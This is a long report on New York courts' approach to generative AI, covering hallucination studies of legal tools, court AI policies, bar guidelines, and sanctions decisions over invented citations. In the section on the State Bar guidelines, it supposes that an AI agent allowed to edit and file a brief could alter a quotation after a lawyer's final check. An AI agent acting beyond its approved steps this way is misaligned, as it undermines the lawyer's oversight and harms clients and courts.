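| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |

With about 200 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by roughly five to seven percentage points, and a shift that size is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the products. The researchers also tested GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, which hallucinated more often than either product. So retrieval seems to have helped, but by much less than a lawyer might expect from a service built on a database of real cases.

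The study counts misdescribing a real case as a hallucination, which is a wider definition than courts usually have in mind. Its rates are also per answer, and one answer may contain several citations. A 17 percent hallucination rate therefore does not mean that 17 percent of the citations were to invented cases.

In the summer of 2024, the court system ran its own trial of research services. The nearly 100 participants completed a survey that recorded their opinions of the products, not how many answers were wrong. They noticed occasional errors, but could not have reported any they missed.

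Participants saw the most potential in preliminary work, such as analyzing many documents at once, finding relevant sources and writing first drafts of legal memos. Their view that the tools would save time overall helps show whether court personnel would want the products, but the committee reported no timings to support it. The Westlaw product in the trial was Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, not the one named in the Stanford results, so the 33 percent figure may not apply to it.

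The court system was concerned about security as well as accuracy. After the trial, its technology division approved the Lexis product's security but found that the Westlaw product did not meet the required standards because it ran outside a secure government cloud network. The vendor expected to fix this by about late 2025.

### Why the old rates are a poor guide to current tools

All these figures describe products from 2024. Vendors have since had two years to change the models and the searches that feed them, so the error rates of 17 and 33 percent may not apply to current services. The committee still relied on these figures in December 2025, and the main text of its report contains no newer measurement of accuracy.

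More recent articles show that errors continue, but they don't show how often AI tools make them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, published in June 2026, warned that popular generative AI models tend to produce false legal information. In November, Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* said that lawyers find new hallucinations in court filings every month.

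Courts might keep seeing as many bad filings even if AI tools have become much more reliable, because lawyers now use them more. Suppose lawyers once received 1,000 AI answers a week and 17 percent, or 170, were wrong. If the error rate fell to 2 percent but lawyers asked ten times as many questions, they would receive 200 wrong answers a week.

### How the committee's description of AI has aged

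The committee's account of next-word prediction is a reasonable introduction to how language models learn to write. The committee's conclusions about what these models can do were too sweeping, and some were out of date when published.

The committee wrote that generative AI programs are designed to imitate human writing, "not to locate information". That was a fair description of the first version of ChatGPT, but by December 2025 ChatGPT had been able to search the web for about a year. A chatbot with a search tool can find a decision, open it and compare it with a draft. It can still misread the decision or fail to search at all, but it no longer has to rely only on patterns from training. General chatbots and specialized research services are also less distinct than the committee suggested, and now often differ mainly in which documents they can search and how carefully the vendor has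 built in checks.

The committee also wrote that AI programs cannot tell true statements from false ones. This exaggerates the problem. Models often produce true statements because accurate text about well-known subjects is common in their training material. The committee's footnote quotes a more careful passage from the 2023 article by Grossman, Grimm and Brown, who allowed for "some bias toward truthful results". Still, a model may write a false statement as fluently as a true one, so the style of an answer is little help in judging whether it is true.

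The account is weakest in inferring that programs that can't tell real citations from fake ones can't do sophisticated legal analysis either. Recalling an obscure citation is a different task from analyzing a decision that is open on the screen. Current models can work through long, difficult problems, including ones in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can verify. A lawyer might reasonably ask one to find weaknesses in an argument without trusting it to recall a page number.

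The New York State Bar Association's article on AI and the courts takes a more favorable view of AI than the committee does. It explains how generative AI can help judges and litigators with research and writing. Lawyers still need to check the output of more capable tools, because better capabilities change the mistakes lawyers are likely to encounter and make the remaining ones harder to spot.

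### How small error rates add up

An AI tool that is right most of the time can still be quite likely to introduce an error into a brief, because a lawyer usually asks it more than one question. If each answer independently has a 17 percent chance of containing an error, the chance that ten answers are all free of errors is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 84 percent. With a 2 percent error rate, the chance of at least one error in ten answers is about 18 percent.

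The last column of the table assumes that a lawyer checks every answer and catches nine out of ten errors. The first two rates come from the 2024 study, and the 2 percent rate is hypothetical.

| Error rate per answer | Chance of at least one error in ten answers, unchecked | Chance after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 98% | 29% |
| 17% | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 18% | 2% |

On these assumptions, a lawyer who uses the 17 percent tool and checks carefully is slightly less likely to file a brief with an error than one who uses the 2 percent tool and checks nothing. Checking also cuts the share of briefs with an error from about one in five to one in 50 for a lawyer who uses the 2 percent tool.

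Real answers are not fully independent. If all ten questions concern the same obscure statute, a tool may get several wrong or all of them right, depending on whether it interprets the statute correctly. For the same average error rate, a brief is therefore more likely to have no errors than if the answers were independent, but a brief with errors may have several.

As AI tools become more reliable, lawyers may start to skip the check because they rarely find anything wrong. A lawyer who asks ten questions a week would get almost two wrong answers a week, on average, at the 2024 error rate of 17 percent. At 2 percent, the average would be one every five weeks, so the lawyer could check every answer for a month and find no errors.

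### The policy for judges and court staff

The court system gave its own personnel much more specific instructions than it later gave lawyers. *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) announced an interim policy on October 10, 2025. The policy covers all judges and other court employees whenever they use a court-owned device or do court work on any device. They must take initial and continuing training, use only approved generative AI tools, and review all output for accuracy and bias. They may not let AI make decisions that a judge has an ethical duty to make.

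Approval of a tool means only that the court system's technology division considers it technically safe. A judge or supervisor may still forbid its use for a particular task. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the approved tools in October 2025 included several Microsoft products, such as Copilot Chat and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* reported that the policy also approved the free version of ChatGPT but prohibited paid subscriptions.

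The policy treats Copilot Chat and ChatGPT differently mainly because of confidentiality. The court system's version of Copilot Chat is private and does not learn from what users enter, while the committee described ChatGPT as a public tool that does learn from it. Employees may not upload confidential information to a program that isn't private. Ropes & Gray notes that the policy counts docketed filings as confidential, although the public can read many of them. A law clerk therefore may not paste a lawyer's brief into ChatGPT to ask whether the cases it cites are real.

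Using a private AI model does not prevent false citations. The policy describes general-purpose AI, on public or private models, as unsuitable for legal research and writing, so this applies to Copilot Chat too. It is less restrictive about the AI features of established legal research services, and advises users to verify their output independently.

The court system began a two-month test of Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees in 2025. In its December 2025 report, the committee wrote that the test was nearly complete and that the vast majority of feedback so far was positive. As with the trial of research services, positive feedback shows that people found the product useful but doesn't establish whether its answers were correct. The committee expected that Copilot Chat might eventually meet all the court system's generative AI needs, in which case it could reconsider the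 approval of ChatGPT.

| | Judges and court staff | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | Approved generative AI only | No approved list in Part 161 |
| General chatbots for research and writing | Described as unsuitable | Should not be prohibited |
| Training | Required | Not required by Part 161 |
| Confidential information | Private programs only | Professional duties apply |
| Review of AI output | Required everywhere | Existing duties apply everywhere; the model rule's review only where a judge adopts it |

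The contrast over chatbots is smaller than it first appears. The statement that they are unsuitable appears in the policy's explanation of how AI works, not in its binding restrictions, and the committee's summary of those restrictions mentions no ban on using an approved chatbot for research. A separate document on judicial ethics, written by one of the committee's subcommittees, lists drafting and citation checking among the tasks where AI may help. That document is easiest to reconcile with the policy if the help comes from a specialized research service.

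The difference in training is harder to justify. The committee called using AI tools without a basic understanding of AI "reckless", and the court system requires its staff to learn before they begin. Lawyers became free to use AI on June 1, 2026, but the committee's guide for them came nearly five months later. The court system has less control over lawyers than over its employees, but it could have published the guide first.

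Judges have also issued orders containing AI errors. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes two federal examples from 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed fabricated case law on a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi misnamed the parties and included allegations not in the original complaint. Checking citations would not have caught Wingate's errors, which concerned the case itself.

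In a Northwestern University survey published in March 2026, more than 60 percent of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22 percent used AI tools daily or weekly. The survey did not cover New York's state judges, but it suggests that judges, as well as lawyers, can introduce AI errors.

State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would treat fabricated legal authority in a judge's order as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a penalty. Hinchey plans to seek its passage in the 2027 session.

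### The courts' guide for lawyers

The committee argued in its annual report that a basic explanation of generative AI would do more to prevent fabricated filings than bans, restrictions or disclosure requirements. It put that idea into practice in its guide for lawyers, issued on October 26, 2026.

According to 何 (2026), in *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, a Chinese-language news report, the committee tells lawyers to understand how AI works and to verify independently every fact, quotation and claim it supplies. It recommends three further precautions:

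- Check AI-generated content carefully in an authoritative legal database such as Westlaw or Lexis.
- Look for hidden bias and inappropriate wording.
- Keep a written record of the verification.

The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) says lawyers "must" keep documentation, whereas 何 presents it as a recommendation. 何's description is more plausible legally, since the committee cannot make rules and Part 161 does not require a written record. Even so, a judge deciding whether a lawyer made a reasonable inquiry might well consider whether the lawyer followed the court system's own advice.

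Lawyers who follow the recommendation to use Westlaw or Lexis still have to open the decision to verify a chatbot's claim, because both services now offer AI-written answers as well as decisions. An AI summary in Westlaw is also a prediction, and it may make the same mistake as the chatbot if both tools rely on the same misleading passage.

Legal databases are also of limited use for checking facts. If AI summarizes a witness's testimony and changes "I did not see the car" to "I did not see the car stop," a lawyer can catch the error only by reading the transcript. Lawyers who follow the guide's advice to verify every fact therefore have to check their own files.

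### What a thorough check involves

A lawyer who wants to catch all the errors described above could check an AI-assisted brief in this order:

1. Open each cited decision in a legal database, and compare its party names, court, date and citation with those in the brief.
2. Go to the cited page and read enough of the decision to confirm that the court said what the brief claims, and that the words do not come from a dissent or a party's argument.
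3. Search the decision for the exact words of each quotation, and look for omissions that change the meaning.
4. Run a citator, such as KeyCite on Westlaw or Shepard's on Lexis, and read any later decision that may have overruled or limited the case.
5. Compare each statement about the client's case with the evidence.
6. After the final edit, check every citation and quotation that has changed.

The last step matters because a new error can enter a brief after a careful check. For example, a partner might ask a chatbot to shorten a brief that an associate has already verified, and the chatbot might reword a quotation but leave the quotation marks in place. Comparing the two versions with ordinary document software would reveal the change in seconds.

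A useful record of the check can be short. For each citation, it might list the page the lawyer read, the point the decision supports, whether the quotation matched, the citator result, the checker's name, and the date. The word "verified" alone proves little. Having to note the supporting page makes it harder to skip the reading, which may matter more than having evidence to show a judge later.

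Lawyers can divide this work, but it is unclear how much they may leave to staff because Part 130 does not specify who must make the inquiry. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports a strict view in its title. A paralegal can reliably confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches, but deciding whether the case supports a legal argument takes legal judgment, so a lawyer should do at least that part.

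AI can also help with checking. A tool that extracts every citation and looks each one up is useful for long filings, where a person's attention may lapse. It is safest as an additional check, because a lawyer who relies on it alone will miss whatever it misses.

### The State Bar's guidelines

Five days after the courts issued their guide, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved a much longer document, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has 96 pages, of which about ten are guidelines and the rest are a glossary and extensive commentary. Katz (2026) reported in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association wanted to keep humans in charge of legal decisions, reduce bias and prevent the unauthorized practice of law.

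The ethics guidelines are non-binding advice, and they are not fully independent of the court system's work. Luca Melchionna, who led the group responsible for them, also belongs to the Advisory Committee and to the subcommittee that helped draft Part 161.

The association places verification of AI-assisted work under diligence, a duty that applies to all of a lawyer's work for a client, and covers candor, accuracy and court submissions in a separate guideline. This distinction is useful because AI errors can do harm without reaching a judge. A client who settles a claim because a lawyer's letter cited an invented case may lose as much as one whose lawyer cites the case in a brief.

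Another guideline covers communication, disclosure and consent. Part 161 concerns disclosure to courts and does not address what lawyers should tell clients. A lawyer who doesn't need to mention AI in a brief may still need to discuss it with the client, for example before entering the client's private information into an outside service.

Two guidelines cover confidentiality, one of them specifically about preserving it when using AI tools. This affects checking as well as drafting, because a lawyer who pastes a whole draft into a public chatbot to check the citations may reveal a client's secrets or case strategy. Entering only the citations would reveal much less, and looking them up in a legal database would avoid the chatbot altogether.

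An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database, revising a document and sending it to someone, without a person approving each step. The association gives agents their own guideline, which it groups with those on supervising lawyers, nonlawyers and vendors. This grouping makes sense because part of the lawyer's problem is controlling what the agent does. An agent with permission to edit and file a brief could change a quotation after the lawyer's final check. The simplest protection is to let the agent prepare the brief but not file it, and to lock the text once a lawyer has approved it.

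Lawyers should not charge clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. They may charge for checking the output, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* explains.

Suppose a brief would take ten hours without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends three hours drafting and editing, then checks 20 citations at ten minutes each, which takes another three hours and 20 minutes. The lawyer may bill for six hours and 20 minutes, so the client saves the cost of three hours and 40 minutes.

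Lawyers who charge by the hour can bill for the time they spend checking, so they aren't penalized for being careful. Lawyers who charge a fixed fee have less financial incentive to check, because each extra hour lowers what they earn per hour from the case.

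## Sanctions for invented citations in New York courts

When errors have been found in AI-assisted briefs that lawyers filed without checking, New York judges have punished the lawyers under rules that don't mention AI. The committee cites two of these decisions to support its view that the existing duty to check a paper covers AI-assisted papers: *Matter of Samuel* (2024), from the Surrogate's Court, Kings County, and *Ader v Ader* (2025), from the New York Supreme Court, New York County. Despite its name, the Supreme Court is New York's main trial court.

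### The two decisions the committee cited

*Samuel* was a dispute over a will in Brooklyn. A lawyer had asked the court in March 2020 to reject the will without a trial, and in September 2023 the judge, Bernard Graham, gave him a final chance to answer the other side's objections. On the morning of the next court conference, the lawyer asked for another week. The opposing lawyer objected, and the first lawyer submitted his reply 40 minutes before the conference.

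Five of the six cases in the reply were wrong or did not exist. The opposing lawyer reported this a week later, and the lawyer who had cited them never responded to the accusation. Graham had no admission or definitive proof that AI was involved, but he needed neither to find the reply frivolous under Part 130, because it made false factual statements about case law. He noted that a Lexis search would have exposed the errors in seconds.

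Graham struck the reply from the record and ordered the lawyer to attend a hearing on financial sanctions. A judge who later looked for the outcome found no published decision. *Samuel* is therefore good authority that a judge may fine a lawyer for invented citations, but it is no guide to the size of the fine.

In *Ader*, a widow sued her son on behalf of her husband's estate over a $13 million loan that the husband had guaranteed. Her lawyers found false quotations and a nonexistent case in the brief by the son's lawyer, who replied that he had accidentally put quotation marks around paraphrases. Justice Joel Cohen did not believe him, because the supposed paraphrases contained bracketed changes and the note "citation omitted", which make sense only in a quotation.

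The widow's lawyers asked for sanctions. The brief opposing their request contained four more citations to nonexistent cases and seven more invented quotations, along with a vehement denial that the defense had used "unvetted AI". At the hearing in September 2025, the son's lawyer first insisted that the cases were not fabricated, then admitted under questioning that AI had produced the false material. He had noticed one of the fakes in a draft and told his staff to delete it, but it was still there when he signed.

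Cohen relied on Part 130 and Rule 3.3, the rule on candor. He ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay the widow's legal costs for the sanctions request and for dealing with the false citations in the earlier brief, but he imposed no fine. He also had the decision sent to disciplinary authorities in New York and New Jersey.

*Samuel* and *Ader* support the committee's point that judges can already punish these filings, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules prevent such filings. In *Ader*, the lawyer filed more false citations while already facing a request for sanctions over earlier ones.

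### How judges arrived at an amount

Part 130 limits fines to $10,000 for a single occurrence, but doesn't specify how large a fine should be within that limit. New York judges first looked to the federal courts for guidance. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge ordered two lawyers to pay $5,000 between them. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), another federal judge in New York fined a lawyer $1,000 for using quotations that the AI model Claude had invented and attributed to real cases.

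In *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip* (2025), Judge Kimon Thermos of the Civil Court of the City of New York adopted the $1,000 figure from *Kaur* and two similar federal cases. A landlord's lawyer had cited seven nonexistent cases while trying to collect almost $45,000 in rent. Thermos dismissed the claim because the landlord's demand for rent was defective, and ordered the lawyer to explain the citations.

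On the morning of the hearing, the lawyer filed a 94-page document that he said showed what he had meant to file. The cases in it were real but mostly irrelevant. One concerned a former football player's contract with a company he had hired for legal services. Some of the case summaries still carried a notice that AI had helped write them. The lawyer admitted using Microsoft Copilot. He then suggested that malware had altered his draft and asked for time to bring in an expert, but dropped that explanation after lunch.

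Thermos considered the 94 pages worse than the original fakes, and he fined the lawyer and referred him to a disciplinary committee. He wrote that a fine would probably have been enough if the lawyer had admitted using Copilot, explained that he had not known it could invent cases, and apologized.

A Staten Island lawyer paid far more despite promptly admitting to a false citation and apologizing. *Grymes Dev. Co. v Fodera* (2025), from the New York Supreme Court, Richmond County, was a dispute about who should pay for a swimming pool built on a neighbor's right of way. The homeowners' lawyer cited and quoted one nonexistent case in a request for judgment without a trial. A title insurer's lawyer reported that the case did not exist. Within days the homeowners' lawyer admitted it, apologized and asked to withdraw the request.

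Justice Wayne Ozzi gave the lawyer credit for his prompt admission and fined him $2,000. He also ordered the lawyer to pay the legal fees of the two opposing companies, which came to $16,993.50. The total of $18,993.50 shows that a lawyer can owe more than the $10,000 limit on fines.

Some judges have ordered only the payment of fees. In *Enterprise v Shvo* (2024), also from the New York Supreme Court, New York County, a lawyer admitted filing an AI-assisted brief without checking it. The defendants had found quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. The lawyer argued that the errors were harmless, partly because the legal principles were correct. Justice Andrea Masley rejected that excuse and was shocked that he had begun checking more carefully only after two judges caught him. She made him pay the defendants' fees for their reply brief and for their letters about his use of AI.

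### The first appellate decision

The Appellate Division's Third Department considered sanctions for invented citations in January 2026 in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a foreclosure case with at least 23 fabricated authorities. The bank's lawyers noticed six of them in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and promised to correct them in the next brief.

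The lawyer never made the corrections he had promised. According to Fisher, his response to the bank's request for sanctions and two later letters to the court contained more fake cases. In his next brief, he conceded that citing fictitious cases was "a serious error" but corrected nothing. The court reviewed earlier papers and found nonexistent cases in a motion that had already won the borrower some relief. At the hearing, the lawyer estimated that 90 percent of his citations were accurate and argued that the fakes were not "germane".

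The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabricated authorities. It fined him another $2,500, and his client $2,500, for a frivolous appeal, because the client, the borrower, kept raising an issue he had already lost. To set the $5,000 fine, Fisher considered the number of fake cases, whether any quotations were fake, whether the lawyer had continued after a warning, whether he had admitted the error and shown remorse, and how much the fakes had affected the proceedings.

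The fine was moderate by those standards. Fisher cited $10,000 penalties from California and Missouri for similar numbers of fabricated citations. Fisher described the filer in the Missouri case, *Kruse v. Karlen*, as an attorney, but the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts correctly identifies the filer as an unrepresented litigant. This makes the $5,000 fine in New York look even more lenient, since courts usually expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves.

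The appellate courts differ slightly on why an invented case is frivolous. Fisher treated it as an argument without legal merit. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), the Second Department treated unverified citations as false statements of material fact in *Matter of Julien v Arthur*, decided in May 2026. Graham had used the same test in *Samuel*, and Ozzi used both tests. The difference could matter if a lawyer cites a fake case for an undisputed point and argues that the falsehood was not material, because that argument would be hard to make under Fisher's approach.

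### Firms, supervisors and opposing lawyers

*Cassata*, the Suffolk County decision of January 2026, arose from a house that collapsed during construction. An associate defending the architect cited two nonexistent cases, attributed an invented quotation to one of them, and cited two real cases for points they did not support. The homeowners' lawyers traced much of the text to another lawyer's brief in an unrelated case. A judge had criticized that brief a year earlier for citing nonexistent cases, but it was still available on Westlaw.

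The associate said that she had copied the brief without checking it and had not used AI. Kevins was not convinced, but thought it did not matter whether she had used AI because the conduct was sanctionable either way. This is the best practical support for the committee's view that responsibility should not depend on the tool. A rule that applied only to AI users would have required the judge to decide whether the associate had used AI, while Part 130 allowed Kevins to punish the unchecked citations without deciding that.

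Kevins struck the associate's papers, fined her and her supervisor $1,000 each, and ordered the firm to pay the homeowners' lawyers $8,000. The supervisor had testified that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although the firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw. Kevins thought his ignorance of AI made him unable to supervise an associate who might be using it. She found that the associate had not intended to deceive anyone, but that the associate, her supervisor and the firm had violated Rule 3.3, partly by failing to correct the false statements promptly after the homeowners' lawyers alerted them.

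The Second Department also held a firm responsible in June 2026, in *Landberg v. City of New York*, the $10,500 case that Mealey's reported. A woman who had tripped on a sidewalk was appealing the dismissal of her claim. Her lawyer's brief relied on three nonexistent cases, misrepresented real ones, and included an invented quotation from New York's highest court that contradicted what that court had held.

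The judges raised the invented citations themselves at the hearing on May 20. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports that they offered the lawyer a 15-minute recess, but he declined. He told them he had found the cases on Westlaw or Lexis, in a book, or in another case or brief. He later admitted that he should have said AI had invented them. The court fined him $8,000. It also fined his firm $2,500, even though he had violated its policy requiring lawyers to check AI-assisted work personally.

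The opposing lawyers had not reported any of the false citations. Flanagan (2026), in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*, quotes the court's criticism of them and concludes that the court now expects lawyers to report fake citations in their opponents' briefs. The court did not fine the opposing lawyers, so this expectation does not yet carry a penalty.

*Landberg* came three weeks after Part 161 took effect, but the brief predated the rule. Flanagan discusses the case and the rule together but does not suggest that the court relied on Part 161. The rule's four sections contain no penalty, and no known decision has penalized a lawyer under it.

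### What raised or lowered the penalty

| Case | False material | Lawyer's response | Lawyer or firm had to pay | Disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Samuel*, January 2024 | Five of six cases wrong or nonexistent | None | Left for a later hearing | None ordered |
| *Enterprise*, December 2024 | False quotations and misused cases | Admitted AI use but called the errors harmless | Part of the opponents' fees | None ordered |
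| *Idehen*, July 2025 | Seven nonexistent cases | Changing excuses | $1,000 fine | Yes |
| *Ader*, October 2025 | At least five nonexistent citations and many false quotations | Denial, then admission | Part of the opponent's fees, with the clients also liable | Yes, in two states |
| *Grymes*, November 2025 | One nonexistent case, with quotations | Admission within days | $2,000 fine and $16,993.50 in fees | None ordered |
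| *LeTennier*, January 2026 | At least 23 fabricated authorities | Excuses and more fakes | $5,000 fine, plus $2,500 for the frivolous appeal | None ordered |
| *Cassata*, January 2026 | Two nonexistent cases, one false quotation, two misused cases | Apology, but vague at first | $2,000 in fines and $8,000 in fees | Judge decided against it |
| *Landberg*, June 2026 | Three nonexistent cases, false quotations, misused cases | Misleading answer, then admission | $10,500 in fines | Left open |

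The number of fake cases a lawyer cites does not reliably predict how much the lawyer must pay. The lawyer in *Grymes* had to pay more than twice as much for one fake case as the lawyer in *LeTennier* was fined for 23 fake cases and a frivolous appeal. Most of the *Grymes* total was for legal fees, which depend on how much work the other side did and whether it asks for the money. In *Landberg*, nobody asked for costs or submitted bills, so the court awarded none.

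Judges consistently cite candor as a reason for leniency, but the fines do not follow a uniform scale. Ozzi reduced the fine in *Grymes* because the lawyer confessed at once, but it was still double the fine in *Idehen*, where the lawyer kept changing his story. Candor seems to matter more when judges decide whether to refer a lawyer for discipline. Both lawyers who were referred had given explanations that the judge did not believe.

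Inexperience has helped lawyers little, and their legal training can count against them. The associate in *Cassata* had been a member of the bar for just over a year, which Kevins considered but did not accept as an excuse. In *Landberg*, the court said the lawyer deserved a much larger fine than the $250 it had imposed in *Julien* on a father who represented himself, because the lawyer had access to Westlaw and was bound by professional rules.

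### The cost to clients

Clients can be held liable even if the judge blames only the lawyer. In *Ader*, Cohen made the lawyer and his clients jointly and severally liable, so the widow could collect the whole amount from any of them. He did not explain what the clients had done wrong with the citations. In *Enterprise*, by contrast, Masley protected the clients by ordering the lawyer to pay "with no charge to the former clients".

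*LeTennier* is different because the court fined the borrower for pursuing a frivolous appeal, not for the fake cases. He may have been involved in those too. Fisher noted that data embedded in many of the documents pointed to a program in the borrower's name, and that the borrower's lawyer seemed unfamiliar with some of them.

Striking or rejecting a paper can hurt a client more than a fine would. In *Cassata*, the architect lost his firm's response to an attack on his 36 defenses. In *Grymes*, Ozzi refused to dismiss the clients' claims, writing that their lawyer's conduct should not harm them. But he denied "with prejudice" their request for judgment without a trial, so they could not simply file a corrected version. The New York State Bar Association describes a harsher outcome in federal court in Manhattan, where a judge entered a default judgment, a loss without a decision on the merits,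 after a lawyer repeated errors and obscured what had happened.

A judge could reduce this harm by letting a new lawyer file a corrected version at the first lawyer's expense. Kevins refused the associate's request for a "redo", partly because a free second attempt would leave the other side paying for wasted work. Making the first lawyer pay would address that objection, but the new filing would still delay the case.

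### Referral for professional discipline

A fine under Part 130 does not affect a lawyer's license. A disciplinary body must act for that to happen. New York's rules for judges require them to take "appropriate action" when they receive information that a lawyer has very likely committed a serious violation of the professional rules. Thermos relied on a state ethics opinion under which a judge must report a lawyer only if the misconduct is serious enough to raise doubts about the lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practice.

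The referral in *Idehen* fits that standard better than the lack of one in *LeTennier*. The lawyer in *LeTennier* filed more fake citations than the lawyer in *Idehen*, kept adding them after a warning, and gave an excuse the court called "incredible", but the court ordered no referral. In *Landberg*, the judges said only that discipline "may be a matter for" the responsible committee. A committee can read a published decision and act without a formal referral, so the lawyers in *LeTennier* and *Landberg* may still face discipline.

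Kevins's review of earlier cases includes one New York lawyer who was publicly censured, in *Matter of Matos* (2025). The First Department based the censure on an earlier reprimand under the rules of the US Patent and Trademark Office, not on a disciplinary case begun in New York. The outcomes of the referrals in *Ader* and *Idehen* are not publicly known, because disciplinary proceedings in New York are generally confidential until a court imposes public discipline.

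### Do the existing rules suffice?

Kevins wrote that the committee had concluded the existing rules were sufficient. The committee's position was a little more modest. It argued that those rules already governed false citations, but still recommended a policy and a model rule to give judges clear and consistent guidance. Kevins then applied the existing rules successfully, but this is not independent evidence for the committee's position, because the committee had relied on earlier decisions in which judges did the same.

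The decisions show that New York judges have enough power to punish invented citations in ordinary civil cases. Judges used Part 130 to fine lawyers, supervisors and firms, shift legal fees, and punish unchecked citations even without proof of AI use. No judge had to excuse a lawyer because the rules lacked a provision on AI. A new rule meant only to make fake citations punishable in these cases would be redundant.

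All of these cases were civil. Part 130 does not allow a judge to impose a fine in a criminal case, so the judge would need another basis for one or would have to leave the matter to disciplinary authorities. Kevins quoted a 1996 decision from a Bronx criminal case about courts' inherent power to protect their ability to function. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama used inherent authority to fine a defense lawyer $5,000 for AI-generated citations. A New York judge might try the same approach, but the cases reviewed here do not test it.

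Courts also rely heavily on opponents to report false material, as they did in *Samuel*, *Enterprise*, *Ader*, *Grymes*, *LeTennier* and *Cassata*. Opponents also reported it in *Wurtenberg v. The City of New York* (2026), where a trial judge agreed that the plaintiff's papers contained fictitious authority. When opponents miss a fake citation or stay silent, as in *Landberg*, detection depends on judges and their staff. In *LeTennier*, the court found fakes in one motion that it had examined only in hindsight, which suggests that some go unnoticed.

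A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to face it. Suppose a lawyer working for a fixed fee can skip three hours of checking, worth $900. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 20 percent chance of containing an invented case, and that someone finds the fake half of the time. If the penalty is $5,000, the average cost of skipping the check is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $500, less than the $900 saved. If someone always finds the fake, the average cost is $1,000 and checking becomes worthwhile.

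With the same 50 percent chance of discovery, a total bill like the one in *Grymes* would raise the average cost to about $1,900. Awarding legal fees may therefore deter lawyers more than modest fines do, and it rewards opponents for checking citations. These numbers are hypothetical and leave out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of discipline, which may worry lawyers more than a fine. The calculation also assumes that lawyers weigh the risk. The lawyer in *Idehen* testified that he had not known that Copilot could invent cases, and a penalty cannot deter lawyers who are unaware of that risk. Kevins herself wrote that education was the best way to prevent such conduct.

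Lawyers in *Ader*, *Idehen* and *LeTennier* kept filing false or AI-written material after being warned, which is strong evidence that a warning and the prospect of a sanction do not stop everyone. But the judges had not yet penalized them when they did this, so their persistence does not show that fines fail to deter lawyers who have had to pay them. Lawyers who were frightened into checking their work also do not appear in the published decisions.

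### What the counts can and cannot show

New York decisions on invented citations have become more common. In July 2025, Thermos looked for earlier state court decisions and found three. Kevins listed eight in January 2026: one from 2024, six from 2025 and one from the first weeks of 2026. The next month, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026) reported at least 13 cases over the past year in which New York state judges had sanctioned or warned people for fake citations, including people without lawyers.

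These numbers do not form a reliable series. Thermos missed *Enterprise*, which had been decided seven months earlier, and Kevins left out two of the three decisions that Thermos had found. All three counts also cover only court decisions, so they exclude invented citations that nobody notices or that a lawyer quietly withdraws.

Even a complete count of decisions could rise while lawyers were becoming more careful. In this hypothetical example, the share of AI-assisted briefs with an invented citation falls by more than half in a year, but the number of known cases quadruples:

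| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted briefs | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 5% | 2% |
| Briefs with an invented citation | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those that someone detects | 20% | 40% |
| Known cases | 10 | 40 |

Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny of citations are both plausible causes of the increase. Similarly, if the count fell, the cause might be better research tools rather than fear of sanctions.

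The counts are even harder to interpret because courts impose sanctions months after the filing. Many of the sanctions imposed in early 2026 were for papers that lawyers had filed before *LeTennier*. The associate in *Cassata* filed her papers one week after Ozzi's decision in *Grymes*, when few lawyers would have had time to read it.

Researchers could run a better test by taking a random sample of briefs from the courts' electronic filing system every few months and checking whether every cited case exists. They could then see whether the share of briefs with an invented case changed after a widely reported sanction. To separate the effect of sanctions from that of better software, they could compare New York with a state where lawyers use the same tools but courts have rarely imposed penalties.

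## Litigants without lawyers

Part 161 covers "attorneys and parties," so a tenant fighting an eviction may use AI to write a motion on the same terms as a large law firm. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) puts the number of people representing themselves ("pro se") in New York's state courts at around 83,000 as of December 2024. The estimate comes from a court report on electronic filing, so it may leave out people who file on paper.

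### The same signature, fewer resources

The equal treatment follows from the committee's reliance on the signature, since under Part 130 an unrepresented litigant's signature certifies as much as a lawyer's. In a passage of *LeTennier* that the New York Appellate Digest quotes, the Third Department also confirmed that both lawyers and litigants may use generative AI to help prepare their papers.

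The Rules of Professional Conduct do not bind people without a law license, and disciplinary committees cannot act against them. Judges therefore rely more on Part 130, which does not apply in small claims or in the town and village courts. Soliman notes that many people in small claims courts represent themselves, so the main financial penalty is unavailable in one of the places where unrepresented litigants are most common.

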